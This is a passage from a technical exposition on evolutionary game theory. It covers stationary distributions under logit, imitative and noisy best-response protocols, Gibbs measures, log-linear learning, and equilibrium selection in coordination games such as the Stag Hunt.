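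The two rates on the right apply at different states, where payoffs generally differ. This is where clever payoffs matter. An i player at x who considers strategy k works out its payoff at the state x + (e_k − e_i)/N. A j player at y who considers k works it out at y + (e_k − e_j)/N, which is the same state. Both agents therefore see the same payoff vector π, because a clever agent's payoffs depend only on what the other N − 1 agents are doing. With the same π on both sides, the frictions d_ij(π) and d_ji(π) are equal and cancel. The condition on ψ then leaves only the payoff difference:

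ρ_ij/ρ_ji = exp((π_j − π_i)/η) = exp((F_j(y) − F_i(x))/η) = exp((f^N(y) − f^N(x))/η).

The last step is the definition of a finite-population potential. The multinomial coefficient accounts for the remaining factor, since moving one agent from i to j multiplies it by

(Nx_i)! (Nx_j)! / [(Nx_i − 1)! (Nx_j + 1)!] = Nx_i/(Nx_j + 1) = x_i/y_j.

So the formula satisfies detailed balance. All switching rates are positive, which makes the process irreducible, so there is no other stationary distribution.

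The eleven hunters from the earlier Stag Hunt example provide a check. When seven hunt stag, a clever hare hunter compares 2 for hare with 2.1 for stag. If this hunter switches, each of the eight stag hunters then makes the same comparison, since seven of their ten possible partners hunt stag. At η = 0.25, each hunter's rate of switching from hare to stag is therefore e^0.4 ≈ 1.49 times the rate of switching back. Four hunters can make the first switch and eight can make the reverse one, so the state with eight stag hunters has 0.5 × 1.49 ≈ 0.75 times the weight of the state with seven. The ratio is the same for logit and Metropolis agents.

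With simple payoffs, logit and Metropolis would no longer agree. A hare hunter would value stag at 1.8 before switching, while a stag hunter would value it at 2.1 after the switch, so the frictions would not cancel. The same ratio of weights would be 0.39 under logit and 0.34 under Metropolis.

The formula for μ contains neither ψ nor d, so agents who know only their own payoff spend exactly the same proportion of time in each state as agents who apply the logit rule to all n strategies, though they may take much longer to approach those proportions.

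### Imitation with committed agents

To keep every strategy available to imitators, Sandholm adds one committed agent for each. The state x still describes only the N ordinary agents. An i player who revises can observe N + n − 1 others, of whom Nx_j + 1 play j. The process therefore moves from x to y with probability proportional to

x_i · (Nx_j + 1) · r_ij

and back with probability proportional to

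y_j · (Ny_i + 1) · r_ji.

After the switch there is one fewer ordinary i player, so Ny_i + 1 = Nx_i, and one more j player, so y_j = (Nx_j + 1)/N. The first two factors have the same product, x_i(Nx_j + 1), in both expressions. They cancel, and detailed balance requires only

μ(y)/μ(x) = r_ij/r_ji = exp((f^N(y) − f^N(x))/η).

The friction condition for imitative protocols, d_ij(π, x) = d_ji(π, y), is what makes the second equality hold. It follows that

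μ(x) = (1/K′) · exp(f^N(x)/η),

with a different constant K′ and no multinomial coefficient.

The cancellation is exact only with one committed agent per strategy. With two per strategy, a similar calculation gives the weights an extra factor ∏_k (Nx_k + 1), which somewhat favours mixed states. This factor matters little in large populations because it grows polynomially in N, while the exponential term changes by factors exponential in N.

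This theorem also requires clever payoffs, although simple payoffs are more natural for imitators. For smooth payoffs, simple and clever payoffs differ by order 1/N per switch. With two strategies, crossing the state space takes at most N switches, so if the rates also vary smoothly with payoffs, the accumulated difference changes relative weights only by a bounded factor. Sandholm and Staudigl likewise get the same large-population results from simple and clever payoffs for protocols with full support. The exact formula at a given N still depends on which payoffs are used.

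### What the multinomial coefficient does

The coefficient's effect is easiest to see when both strategies give the same payoff, as in a game with two agents, two strategies and a constant potential.

| Protocol | Both play 0 | One plays each | Both play 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Imitative | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each direct chooser in effect tosses a coin, and two of the four outcomes have one agent on each strategy. For the imitators, if both ordinary agents play 0, a revising agent sees three others, of whom only the agent committed to 1 plays 1, so the chance of meeting a 1 player is 1/3. If the ordinary agents play different strategies, the 0 player gets the revision opportunity half the time and then meets a 1 player with probability 2/3, so the chance of moving to the state where both play 1 is also 1/3. All moves between neighbouring states are equally likely,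 so the three states have equal long-run probability.

The gap widens with N. If 100 agents have no incentives, direct choosers spend about 96 percent of the time in states where between 40 and 60 of them play strategy 1. Imitators spend 21 percent of the time in these states, because they visit all 101 states equally often.

Sandholm (2006), in *Simple Formulas for Stationary Distributions and Stochastically Stable States*, attributes the pull towards the centre to the random assignment of revision opportunities. When most agents play 1, most opportunities go to agents playing 1, so even if agents switch with a constant probability, more leave 1 than join it. Imitation opposes this pull with equal strength, because a common strategy is also easier to find and copy.

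### Large populations at a fixed noise level

As N grows with η fixed, both distributions concentrate on a small set of states. By Stirling's approximation, log m! is about m log m − m, so

log[N!/∏_k (Nx_k)!] ≈ −N Σ_k x_k log x_k.

The sum on the right, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the population state. For smooth limiting payoffs, f^N(x) is also approximately N f(x), where f is the potential of the continuous-population game. Apart from a constant, log μ(x) under a direct protocol is therefore about N/η times

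f(x) − η Σ_k x_k log x_k.

Small differences in this function become enormous differences in weight as N grows. The grid has at most (N + 1)^n points, too few for the combined weight of the low-weight states to offset these differences. Direct choosers therefore spend nearly all their time close to the states where this function is largest, and imitators close to the states where f itself is largest.

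These functions also increase along the mean dynamics of the two kinds of protocol. In a potential game, the mean dynamic therefore leads a large population to a nearby local maximum, while the stationary distribution puts the most weight on the global maximum.

The coordination game F(x) = (x_1, 2x_2) from the previous section has the potential

f(x) = x_1²/2 + x_2²,

which equals 1/2 when everyone plays strategy 1, falls to 1/3 at the mixed equilibrium and reaches 1 when everyone plays strategy 2. Imitators in a large population therefore nearly all play strategy 2 at every noise level. For direct choosers with η = 1, setting the derivative of potential plus entropy to zero gives

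log(x_2/(1 − x_2)) = 3x_2 − 1,

whose only solution is x_2 ≈ 0.804. At η = 0.5 the peak is at 0.980.

The exact formulas show the size of the effect in a population of 100 with η = 1. Under Sandholm's version of random matching, where agents may also meet themselves, the potential is 34.1 higher when everyone plays strategy 2 than when 80 agents play strategy 2 and 20 play strategy 1. Imitators are therefore all on strategy 2 about 6 × 10^14 times as often as they are at that 80–20 split. For direct choosers, the split's weight is also multiplied by the 5 × 10^20 ways to choose which 20 agents play strategy 1, so the split is about 830,000 times as frequent as unanimity on strategy 2.

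Entropy can also move the population to a different equilibrium. In a two-strategy game from Sandholm's 2006 paper, strategy 0 has payoff 0 and strategy 1 has payoff 81x² − 108x + 203/6, where x is the share playing 1. The potential has one peak at x ≈ 0.503 and another, higher by about 0.042, at x = 1. Entropy is about log 2 ≈ 0.693 at the first peak and zero at the second. Under logit choice, the population therefore concentrates near an even split if 0.693η exceeds 0.042, which requires η above roughly 0.06, and near x = 1 otherwise. An η of 0.06 is a very low noise level relative to the game's payoffs, which range from about −2 to 34. Imitative exponential protocols select x = 1 at every η.

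Sandholm shows that one can construct such a game for any noise level, however small. A prediction for vanishing noise may therefore fail at the actual noise level. If it does, the predicted split between strategies can only be too uneven. Suppose a mixed state x* has the highest potential in a two-strategy game. Any state further from an even split than x* has lower entropy and no higher potential, so a logit population does not concentrate there at any η.

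The two kinds of protocol also differ in how far the population strays from an interior peak. In the two-road example with η = 1 and 100 drivers, a quadratic approximation gives a standard deviation of about 0.058 for imitators and 0.038 for direct choosers. Direct choosers vary less because entropy adds to the curvature at their peak.

### Vanishing noise

If η now goes to zero, the entropy term disappears and both kinds of protocol select the states that maximize f. Taking the limits in the opposite order gives the same answer. For fixed N, vanishing noise puts all the weight on maximizers of f^N, and f^N/N approaches f as N grows. In both double limits,

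(η/N) log μ(x) → f(x) − max f.

The weight on a state thus vanishes at a rate equal to how far its potential falls below the maximum. In *Large deviations and stochastic stability in the small noise double limit*, Sandholm and Staudigl obtain the same rate for logit choice in a class of three-strategy coordination games with a potential. Their assumptions on the process hold only asymptotically, so they cannot use a closed-form distribution and instead compute how unlikely moves between equilibria are. Their result suggests that the rate does not depend on the assumptions needed for the exact formula.

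Sandholm's three-strategy illustration is a common interest game, in which two matched agents always earn the same amount. They earn 1, 2 or 3 if they both play strategy 1, 2 or 3, and nothing if they play different strategies. The payoffs and potential are

F(x) = (x_1, 2x_2, 3x_3) and f(x) = (x_1² + 2x_2² + 3x_3²)/2.

Each of the three conventions is a strict equilibrium and a local maximum of the potential, with values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The potential is lowest, at 3/11, where all three strategies have the same payoff.

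With N agents who may meet themselves, the finite-population potential is k(N + 1)/2 when everyone plays strategy k. Ten agents with η = 1 therefore spend e^5.5 ≈ 245 times as long with everyone on strategy 3 as with everyone on strategy 2, and about 60,000 times as long as with everyone on strategy 1. These ratios are the same for direct choosers and imitators, because there is only one way to put everyone on a given strategy. But direct choosers spend much of their time in mixed states. At η = 1 and large N, they concentrate near the state where strategies 1, 2 and 3 have shares 0.071, 0.077 and 0.852. Potential plus η times entropy is about 1.62 there, compared with 1.5 when everyone plays strategy 3.

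In this game the average payoff is exactly twice the potential, so agents end up at the convention that is best for everyone. This happens because the game is one of common interest, and exponential protocols don't guarantee it in other games. In the Stag Hunt with h = 2 and s = 3, the same theorems imply that agents end up at the hare convention, although everyone would earn more if all hunted stag.

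### Blume's Gibbs measure

The multinomial coefficient drops out of the direct formula if one keeps track of who plays what. Let s = (s_1, …, s_N) list each agent's strategy, and let x(s) be the resulting population state. Under a direct exponential protocol, all profiles that lead to the same state are equally likely, so the probability of any one of them is

μ(s) = exp(f^N(x(s))/η)/Z,

where Z is the sum of the exponentials over all profiles. This is the Gibbs distribution of Blume's models, also called a Gibbs measure. Adding up the profiles that belong to a state brings the multinomial coefficient back. For imitators, the probability of a profile is proportional to exp(f^N/η) divided by that coefficient, so each individual profile at an even split has far less weight than its potential alone would suggest.

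Blume shows in *Population Games* why logit choice, which he calls the log-linear rule, needs a potential to satisfy detailed balance. Detailed balance requires the product of the transition probabilities around any loop to be the same in both directions. In one kind of loop, one player switches strategies, then a second player does, and then each switches back in the same order. Under the log-linear rule, the logarithm of the ratio between the two products is the sum of the payoff gains at the four steps, divided by η. The gains must therefore sum to zero around every such loop, which is the condition for a potential to exist. Longer loops break down into loops of this kind, so the rule satisfies detailed balance exactly when the game has a potential.

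Blume's version also covers players on a network who interact only with their neighbours. If each pair of neighbours plays a symmetric two-player potential game, the potential of the whole profile is the sum of the pairwise potentials over all links. If the pairwise potential is highest when both players choose some strategy t, the profile in which everyone chooses t maximizes the sum on any network. In the Stag Hunt with h = 2 and s = 3, the pairwise potential is 2 for two hare hunters, 1 for two stag hunters and 0 for a mixed pair, so as the noise vanishes, long-run play concentrates on everyone hunting hare on every network.

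The shape of the network does matter when neighbours want to differ. If four players are each linked only to a fifth in the centre, the potential is highest when the four make the same choice and the fifth makes the opposite one. On other networks a different arrangement maximizes the potential, and on some, no arrangement lets every pair of neighbours differ.

### Log-linear learning in engineering

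Engineers use the Gibbs measure to design distributed systems. They start with a goal, such as having a set of sensors cover as much ground as possible, and choose the agents' payoffs so that the goal becomes the potential. Leslie and Marden (2011) point out in *Equilibrium selection in potential games with noisy rewards* that many optimization problems can be written as a potential game whose potential maximizer is the optimal solution.

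One way to design a potential game is to set each agent's payoff equal to its marginal contribution. If W(a) is the value of the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_N), agent i receives W(a) minus the value the others would produce if i did nothing. The subtracted term does not depend on i's own action, so when i changes its action, its payoff changes by exactly as much as W. The agents can then follow log-linear learning, in which one randomly chosen agent at a time revises by the logit rule. With low noise, the system spends most of its time at the optimum, without a central controller having to find it.

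The Gibbs measure also limits how far noise can lower the average potential. Of all distributions over profiles, it maximizes average potential plus η times entropy. Putting all weight on a profile with the highest potential gives zero entropy, so the maximized sum is at least the maximum potential. With N agents and two actions each, entropy is at most N log 2, so the average potential under the Gibbs measure is at most ηN log 2 below the maximum.

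Real systems seldom meet all the conditions of the theorem. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, argue that the method's appeal goes beyond the explicit formula, and ask how far its assumptions can be relaxed while it still selects potential maximizers. They consider the timing of revisions, limits on the available actions, and agents who learn only from the payoffs they receive. However, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, show that the selection result can fail if the game lacks an exact potential, and that it can depend on who revises when.

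#### Noisy messages between agents

*Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies agents who receive unreliable reports of their neighbours' actions. Each agent on a network chooses 0 or 1 and earns a fixed amount for every neighbour who makes the same choice. A message from a neighbour arrives with the wrong value with probability p. In a second version, it is lost with probability ε.

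Suppose first that agents average over this noise before they choose. The expected payoff from matching a neighbour is a constant plus κ times the true payoff, where κ = 1 − 2p for wrong messages and κ = 1 − ε for lost ones. The constant cancels in the logit formula, so agents behave exactly as if they had perfect information and a noise level of η/κ. The long-run distribution is therefore still a Gibbs measure, but with this higher noise level. On a ring of 100 agents with perfect information, η = 0.5 and payoffs of 1 per matching neighbour, about 88 of the 100 links join matching agents on average. If a tenth of all messages are wrong, κ is 0.8 and the number falls to about 83.

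Now suppose agents treat a single batch of messages as the truth. With η = 0.5 and p = 0.1, an agent whose only neighbour plays 1 chooses 1 with log odds of 1.42. With two such neighbours, the true payoff advantage doubles, but the log odds rise only to 2.05. Choice probabilities are therefore no longer exponential in true payoffs, and Akyol and Vasconcelos find that the process is generally not reversible and has no closed-form stationary distribution. The process resembles the Gibbs case only when η is large, because the logit formula is then nearly linear and agents get nearly the same result whether they average before or after applying it.

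They also simulated rings, grids, stars and random graphs of 100 agents. At η = 2 the two ways of handling messages performed almost equally well, while at η = 0.5 averaging led to clearly more coordination. About five to ten messages per neighbour at each revision gave most of the benefit.

#### Ruling out the worst mistakes

Log-linear learning gives every choice positive probability, so the system visits every joint action infinitely often, including the worst. This is a drawback when some outcomes are dangerous. In *Truncated Noisy Best-Response Algorithms*, Singh and Brown (2026) let agents randomize only among actions whose payoffs are within a tolerance b of the best response's payoff. They study two agents with marginal-contribution payoffs and a goal W with diminishing returns, meaning that each addition is worth less when more is already in place. Every Nash equilibrium of such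 a game achieves at least half the highest value of W.

One of their examples has three actions per agent and the following values of W.

| | Agent 2: first action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: first action | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Second action | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Third action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

There are two equilibria, with values 1 and 0.51. Exact best responders who start at the second never leave it. With a tolerance of b = 0.1, agent 1 can switch from the second equilibrium to the first action, because this lowers the value by only 0.01, and agent 2's best response then takes the system to the optimum. The agents stay there, because no action within the tolerance leads away. By the Gibbs formula, log-linear learning with η = 0.1 would spend 84 percent of its time at the optimum and about 3 percent at joint actions with values of 0.51 or less. Raising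 b to 0.2, however, lets the agents leave the optimum, and all nine joint actions then recur.

Singh and Brown prove bounds for every tolerance b below 1/2. If the system settles on a single joint action, that action's value exceeds 1/2 + b. If the system keeps moving among a set of joint actions that excludes the optimum, the best of them also has a value above 1/2 + b, and all have values of at least 1/2 − b/2. If the set includes the optimum, all have values of at least 1/2 − 3b/2. A larger tolerance improves the guarantee on the best outcome but weakens the guarantee on the worst.

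These bounds apply only to two agents, and Singh and Brown report no straightforward extension to more. The exact stationary distribution also no longer holds under truncation, because some switches become possible in only one direction, which violates detailed balance. The system may also have several sets of joint actions that it cannot leave once it enters them, so its long-run behaviour can depend on where it starts.

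## How the cost of mistakes selects an equilibrium in two-strategy games

The exact formulas for potential games cover only exponential protocols. With two strategies, however, detailed balance holds under any protocol with full support, so the birth-and-death formula also applies to best response with mutations (BRM) and probit choice. Logit, BRM and probit all approach exact best response as noise vanishes. In some coordination games they still lead the population to different conventions, because the probability of a mistake vanishes at a different rate under each rule, and the payoff lost by the mistake affects each rate differently.

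### The cost of a mistake

Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, studies a class of noisy best response rules that he takes from Blume. A revising agent switches to the other strategy with a probability σ(a), which depends only on that strategy's current payoff advantage a and on the noise level η. As η goes to zero, σ(a) tends to one if a is positive and to zero if a is negative. The cost of switching to a strategy that pays d less than the current one is

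κ(d) = −lim_{η→0} η log σ(−d).

The cost function κ is the two-strategy version of the unlikelihood of a choice. When the noise level η is low, a mistake has probability roughly exp(−κ(d)/η), where d is the payoff disadvantage of the new strategy. If one mistake has twice the cost of another, its probability is therefore about the square of the other's. Sandholm requires κ to be zero for switches to a better strategy, positive for switches to a worse one, and never decreasing in d.

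Under BRM, the agent makes a mistake with the same probability ε whatever the loss. To put this on the same scale as the other rules, set η = −1/log ε, so that ε = exp(−1/η). Then −η log σ(−d) equals 1 at every noise level, and

κ(d) = 1 for every d > 0.

Under logit choice σ(−d) = 1/(1 + exp(d/η)), which gives

−η log σ(−d) = d + η log(1 + exp(−d/η)).

The last term is at most η log 2, so it vanishes with η and leaves κ(d) = d.

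For probit choice, let independent normal shocks with variance η disturb the two payoffs. The difference between the shocks has variance 2η, so σ(−d) = Φ(−d/√(2η)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For large z, Φ(−z) is close to exp(−z²/2)/(z√(2π)). Substituting z = d/√(2η) turns the exponent into −d²/(4η). The factor in front of the exponential changes too slowly to matter once one multiplies its logarithm by η, so

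κ(d) = d²/4.

Doubling the payoff loss therefore leaves the probability of a mistake unchanged under BRM, roughly squares it under logit, and raises it to about the fourth power under probit. Under probit, −η log σ(−d) approaches its limit slowly as η falls. For a loss of 1, it is 0.44 at η = 0.1 and 0.28 at η = 0.01, compared with a limit of 0.25.

*Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games* (Staudigl, 2012) gives the probit cost as d²/2 because it assumes each shock has variance η/2. This choice of variance multiplies all costs by the same factor, so it does not affect which equilibrium the rule selects.

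### The ordinal potential

Let Δ(x) = F_1(x) − F_0(x) be the payoff advantage of strategy 1 when a share x of the population plays it. The relative cost κ̃(a) = κ(a) − κ(−a) gives the cost a sign: it is κ(a) if strategy 1 is ahead by a, and −κ(−a) if a is negative, so that strategy 1 is behind. Sandholm's ordinal potential adds up the relative costs from the state where everyone plays strategy 0:

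I(x) = ∫_0^x κ̃(Δ(y)) dy.

Like an ordinary potential, I rises whenever agents switch to the better strategy, but how steeply it rises depends on the rule. Under BRM, the slope of I is 1 or −1 except at ties. Under logit, the slope is the payoff difference, so I is the ordinary potential of the game, up to a constant. Under probit, the slope is a quarter of the squared payoff difference, with the sign of the difference. For all direct exponential protocols, the ratio of the switching rates is exp(a/η), so they have the relative cost κ̃(a) = a and the same ordinal potential as logit.

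In a coordination game, strategy 1 is worse than strategy 0 below the mixed equilibrium x* and better above it, so the function I starts at zero, falls until x* and then rises. To leave the convention of playing strategy 0, enough agents must make mistakes to bring the population to x*, and from there best responses can take it to the other convention. The depth of I at x* is the total cost of these mistakes, divided by N. The rise in I from x* to x = 1 is the corresponding cost of leaving the convention of playing strategy 1. I(1) is this rise minus the depth at x*, so the population ends up playing strategy 1 if I(1) is positive and strategy 0 if it is negative.

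### The double-limit theorem

Sandholm proves that, uniformly over all states,

(η/N) log μ(x) → I(x) − max I

in both the small noise double limit and the large population double limit. The same holds if η shrinks while N grows, whatever their relative speeds. The limit has the same form as for exponential protocols in potential games, with I in place of f. Nearly all the weight therefore lies close to the states where I is highest.

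The proof starts from the birth-and-death formula. Taking logarithms and multiplying by η/N gives

(η/N) log[μ(x)/μ(0)] = (1/N) Σ_{j=1}^{Nx} η log[σ(Δ_j)/σ(−Δ_j)] + (η/N) log C(N, Nx).

Here Δ_j is the payoff advantage of strategy 1 for a clever agent whose switch moves the state between (j − 1)/N and j/N, and C(N, Nx) is the binomial coefficient. This coefficient is at most 2^N, so the last term is at most η log 2 and goes to zero with η in either order of limits.

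The other term is a Riemann sum, which approximates the area under a curve by strips of width 1/N. As η goes to zero, the height of each strip tends to κ̃(Δ_j). If η goes to zero first, the heights reach these limits and the sum then converges to the integral I(x) as N grows. Taking N to infinity first gives the same result, since the sum becomes an integral whose integrand then converges as η goes to zero.

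This argument determines each weight only relative to μ(0). The N + 1 weights sum to one, so they cannot all shrink exponentially as η vanishes. The largest weight therefore has a decay rate of zero, which is why the theorem subtracts max I.

Under imitation with rare mutations, by contrast, the two double limits can differ. The theorem also does not resolve ties, because it describes only exponential rates. If I is equally high at two states, their weights could still differ by a factor such as √N.

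Entropy also matters at a fixed positive noise level, but it is symmetric about an even split and so favors neither convention. In his 2006 paper on stationary distributions, Sandholm shows that under BRM and logit, if the two conventions are the only candidates, a population that settles near one at some noise level does not settle near the other at any noise level.

### Linear payoffs and risk dominance

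In the Stag Hunt with random matching, stag's advantage is Δ(x) = sx − h, where x is the share hunting stag. Integrating the relative costs from 0 to 1 gives:

| Rule | I(1) | h = 2, s = 3 | h = 2, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRM | 1 − 2h/s | −0.33 | 0.20 |
| Logit | s/2 − h | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probit | [(s − h)³ − h³]/(12s) | −0.19 | 0.32 |

All three expressions change sign at s = 2h. With h = 2, the population therefore ends up hunting hare if s is below 4 and stag if s is above 4, whichever rule the agents use.

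The rules select the same equilibrium because payoffs are linear. Stag's advantage at a distance t above x* equals hare's advantage at a distance t below it, so mistakes at these two states have the same cost under any rule that depends only on the payoff difference. These costs cancel when the two basins are compared, leaving only the costs from the part of the longer basin that has no counterpart in the shorter one. A strategy is risk dominant, a term from Harsanyi and Selten, if it is the best response at more than half of all states. In games with linear payoffs, every noisy best response rule selects the risk-dominant strategy.

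The payoffs of a single match also show which convention is risk dominant. A hunter who switches from stag to hare while the partner keeps hunting stag loses s − h, and one who switches from hare to stag while the partner keeps hunting hare loses h. The risk-dominant convention is the one where switching alone loses more. With s = 3 and h = 2, the losses are 1 and 2, so hare is risk dominant.

Sandholm computed the stationary distributions for 100 agents with h = 2 and s = 3. Under his BRM rule, agents mutate with probability ε = 0.10 and then pick a strategy at random, so the probability of a mistake is 0.05. Nearly all the weight falls on states with 88 to 100 hare hunters. Under logit with η = 0.25, virtually all of it falls on the two states with 99 or 100 hare hunters. For BRM, the birth-and-death formula implies that the ratio of time near the stag convention to time near the hare convention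 is 19^(−33), or about e^(−97). The limit theorem's approximation is e^(−100), which is fairly accurate at this population size and error rate.

### A Stag Hunt with nonlinear payoffs

Now let stag pay sx² while hare still pays 2. A few extra stag hunters help little when stag hunters are rare and a great deal when they are common. Blume suggests a similar reading for nonlinear games in general, in which agents decide whether to join a network whose value depends on how many have joined. The mixed equilibrium is x* = √(2/s), and integrating the relative costs gives

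BRM: I(1) = 1 − 2√(2/s),
logit: I(1) = s/3 − 2,
probit: I(1) = s²/20 − s/3 + 1 − (16/15)√(2/s).

These become positive at s = 8 for BRM, s = 6 for logit and s ≈ 5.37 for probit. Blume had already shown in his 1994 draft that BRM and logit switch at different points in an equivalent game. The table gives the selected convention at the values of s that Sandholm uses, with I(1) in brackets.

| s | x* | BRM | Logit | Probit |
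|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | hare (−0.26) | hare (−0.33) | hare (−0.09) |
| 5.75 | 0.59 | hare (−0.18) | hare (−0.08) | stag (0.11) |
| 7 | 0.53 | hare (−0.07) | stag (0.33) | stag (0.55) |
| 8.5 | 0.49 | stag (0.03) | stag (0.83) | stag (1.26) |

BRM selects stag once stag is the better choice at more than half of the states. Logit compares average payoffs over all states, which are s/3 for stag and 2 for hare. Probit squares the payoff differences, so large ones count for more. Hare's advantage never exceeds 2, while stag's reaches s − 2 when everyone hunts stag. Once s exceeds 4, the largest losses therefore come from mistakes that start to undo the stag convention. As s rises, probit is the first of the three rules to select stag because it gives large losses the most weight.

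Sandholm compares leaving a convention to swimming upstream. Under BRM, the current is equally strong everywhere, so only the distance matters. Under logit, the current's strength varies, so a short swim against a strong current may be harder than a long one against a weak current.

At s = 7 the two rules predict opposite behaviour. In Sandholm's distributions for 100 agents, BRM with ε = 0.10 puts nearly all its weight on states with at least 88 hare hunters, while logit with η = 0.25 puts virtually all its weight on the state where all 100 hunt stag. The hare convention has the larger basin of attraction in the mean dynamic under both rules, so the mean dynamic does not reveal this difference.

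By the birth-and-death formula, the BRM population spends about 900 million times as long near the hare convention as near the stag convention. Under logit, the state where everyone hunts stag has more than 10^60 times the weight of the state where everyone hunts hare.

Greater sensitivity to payoffs can favour either strategy. In one of Sandholm's examples, strategy 1's payoff is 7 below strategy 0's for x up to 1/9, 1 below it from there to x = 2/3, and k above it for larger x. BRM selects strategy 0 for every positive k. Logit switches to strategy 1 at k = 4, but probit switches only at k = √18 ≈ 4.24, because it gives extra weight to the states where strategy 1 is far behind. For k between these two values, only logit selects strategy 1.

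Outside coordination games, the three rules can each select a different equilibrium. In Sandholm's example, the payoff difference is −1 for x below 5/9, 6 between 5/9 and 2/3, −3 between 2/3 and 8/9, and 5 above 8/9. The candidate equilibria are the two unanimous states and the state in which two thirds of the population plays strategy 1.

| Rule | I(0) | I(2/3) | I(1) | Selected state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
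| BRM | 0 | −0.44 | −0.56 | 0 |
| Logit | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Probit | 0 | 0.86 | 1.06 | 1 |

### When every rule agrees

A modeller seldom knows exactly how mistakes depend on payoffs, so it helps to know when the answer doesn't matter. Sandholm's test uses the whole distribution of payoff advantages. Let A_i(a) be the share of states at which strategy i pays more than the alternative by more than a. Strategy i is stochastically dominant if

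A_i(a) ≥ A_j(a) for every a ≥ 0.

At a = 0 this compares the sizes of the two basins, which is risk dominance. Stochastic dominance also requires the same inequality at every higher threshold. The term comes from the theory of choice under risk, where one lottery dominates another if, for every prize level, it is at least as likely to exceed that level.

Sandholm proved that in a coordination game, the convention of playing strategy i maximizes I under every noisy best response rule if and only if strategy i is stochastically dominant. If the inequality is also strict at a = 0, all the weight concentrates on that convention.

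To see why, build up the cost function κ from small increments. An increment at the threshold a adds to the cost of a mistake at every state where the better strategy's advantage exceeds a. Adding up over all thresholds gives

I(1) = ∫ [A_1(a) − A_0(a)] dκ(a).

Because κ never falls, every increment is positive or zero, so I(1) cannot be negative if A_1 is at least as large as A_0 everywhere. Under BRM, the only increment is at a = 0, so only the sizes of the basins matter. Under logit, the increments are spread evenly over all thresholds, and under probit they grow with a.

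For the converse, suppose A_1(b) is smaller than A_0(b) at some threshold b. If a rule's cost is low for losses up to b and jumps to a very high level beyond b, the bracket at b dominates the integral and I(1) is negative. Such a rule exists because every function that meets Sandholm's conditions on κ is the cost function of some noisy best response rule.

In the nonlinear Stag Hunt, hare is ahead by more than a when x is below √((2 − a)/s), and stag is ahead by more than a when x is above √((2 + a)/s). Stag is therefore stochastically dominant if

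√((2 + a)/s) + √((2 − a)/s) ≤ 1 for every a between 0 and 2.

The left side is largest at a = 0, so the condition holds when s is at least 8. Hare is stochastically dominant only if s is at most 4, since above that stag's largest advantage exceeds hare's. For s between 4 and 8, some noisy best response rules select stag and others select hare. At s = 5, for example, BRM, logit and probit all select hare, but a rule with cost d⁴, which makes large mistakes even rarer than probit does, would select stag. Agreement among the three standard rules therefore does not establish stochastic dominance.

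In 1994, Blume gave a closely related condition for payoff differences that rise smoothly with x. Let p(d) be the state at which strategy 1's payoff exceeds strategy 0's by d. He showed that strategy 1 wins under all rules that treat the strategies alike if its maximum advantage is larger than strategy 0's and p(d) + p(−d) ≤ 1 for every d up to strategy 0's maximum advantage. Since A_1(d) = 1 − p(d) and A_0(d) = p(−d), the inequality is the same comparison of advantages, A_1(d) ≥ A_0(d). According to Sandholm, Blume's 2003 version gives three sufficient conditions on the curvature and symmetry of the payoff difference. Sandholm's theorem gives a condition that is necessary as well as sufficient, and it also covers coordination games whose payoff differences are not monotone.

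Blume's draft also allows agents to differ in how they make mistakes. If payoffs meet his condition and each agent's rule treats the strategies alike, the population still reaches the same convention. Intuitively, any sequence of mistakes that ends the favoured convention has a mirror image that ends the other one. The same agents can make the mirrored mistakes in the same order, and at each step they lose no more than in the original sequence.

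### Mistakes that depend on more than the payoff difference

The results so far assume that reversing the payoff difference reverses the odds, a property Blume calls skew-symmetry. Under such a rule, agents respond to payoffs and have no built-in bias towards either strategy. Blume proves that with linear payoffs every skew-symmetric rule selects the risk-dominant strategy, and that every rule without the property selects the other strategy in at least one coordination game.

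A modest bias in mistakes does not affect selection in the limit as η goes to zero. If mistakes away from stag are always three times as likely as mistakes away from hare, the factor of three adds a bounded term, while the costs divided by η grow without bound. For the same reason, selection does not change if stag hunters revise more often than hare hunters.

A bias in the exponent, however, can change which equilibrium is selected. Suppose that agents in the linear Stag Hunt with h = 2 and s = 3 judge hare correctly but badly overrate stag with probability ε and badly underrate it with probability ε³. Leaving the hare convention takes mistakes by two thirds of the population, at a cost of 1 each. Leaving the stag convention takes mistakes by only one third, but each costs 3. Divided by the population size, the total cost is 2/3 for leaving hare and 1 for leaving stag, so stag is selected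 even though it is risk dominated. Blume constructs such a case with shocks whose average is zero at every noise level.

Mistake probabilities may also depend on the population state in other ways. Bergin and Lipman showed in 1996 that if this dependence is arbitrary, a suitable choice of mistake probabilities can select any strict equilibrium, so a useful prediction needs some restriction on mistakes. Maruta (2002), in *Binary games with state dependent Stochastic choice*, distinguishes behaviour driven mainly by aspiration from behaviour driven mainly by imitation, and classifies strategies by how strongly one player's switch affects the payoffs of others. In Maruta's main theorem, selection in linear coordination games depends on the balance between risk dominance, the aspiration or imitation effect, and these externalities.

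Two simple rules show how levels of payoffs can shift the outcome in the linear Stag Hunt with h = 2. Suppose that agents are more careful when they are doing well, so that the cost of a mistake equals the payoff they currently earn. Leaving the hare convention then costs 2 × 2/s = 4/s per agent, and leaving the stag convention costs

∫_{2/s}^1 sx dx = s/2 − 2/s.

Stag is selected once s exceeds √12 ≈ 3.46, although it is not risk dominant until s reaches 4. Suppose instead that agents err more readily when the other strategy pays well, so that the cost of a mistake is 6 minus that strategy's payoff. Because hare's payoff is steady, stag hunters remain likely to switch to hare by mistake, and stag is selected only once s exceeds 4.5.

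### Agents who care about risk

In a random match, hunting stag is a gamble. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, let agents evaluate this gamble by the entropic risk measure instead of its expected payoff. A random payoff R is then worth

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)].

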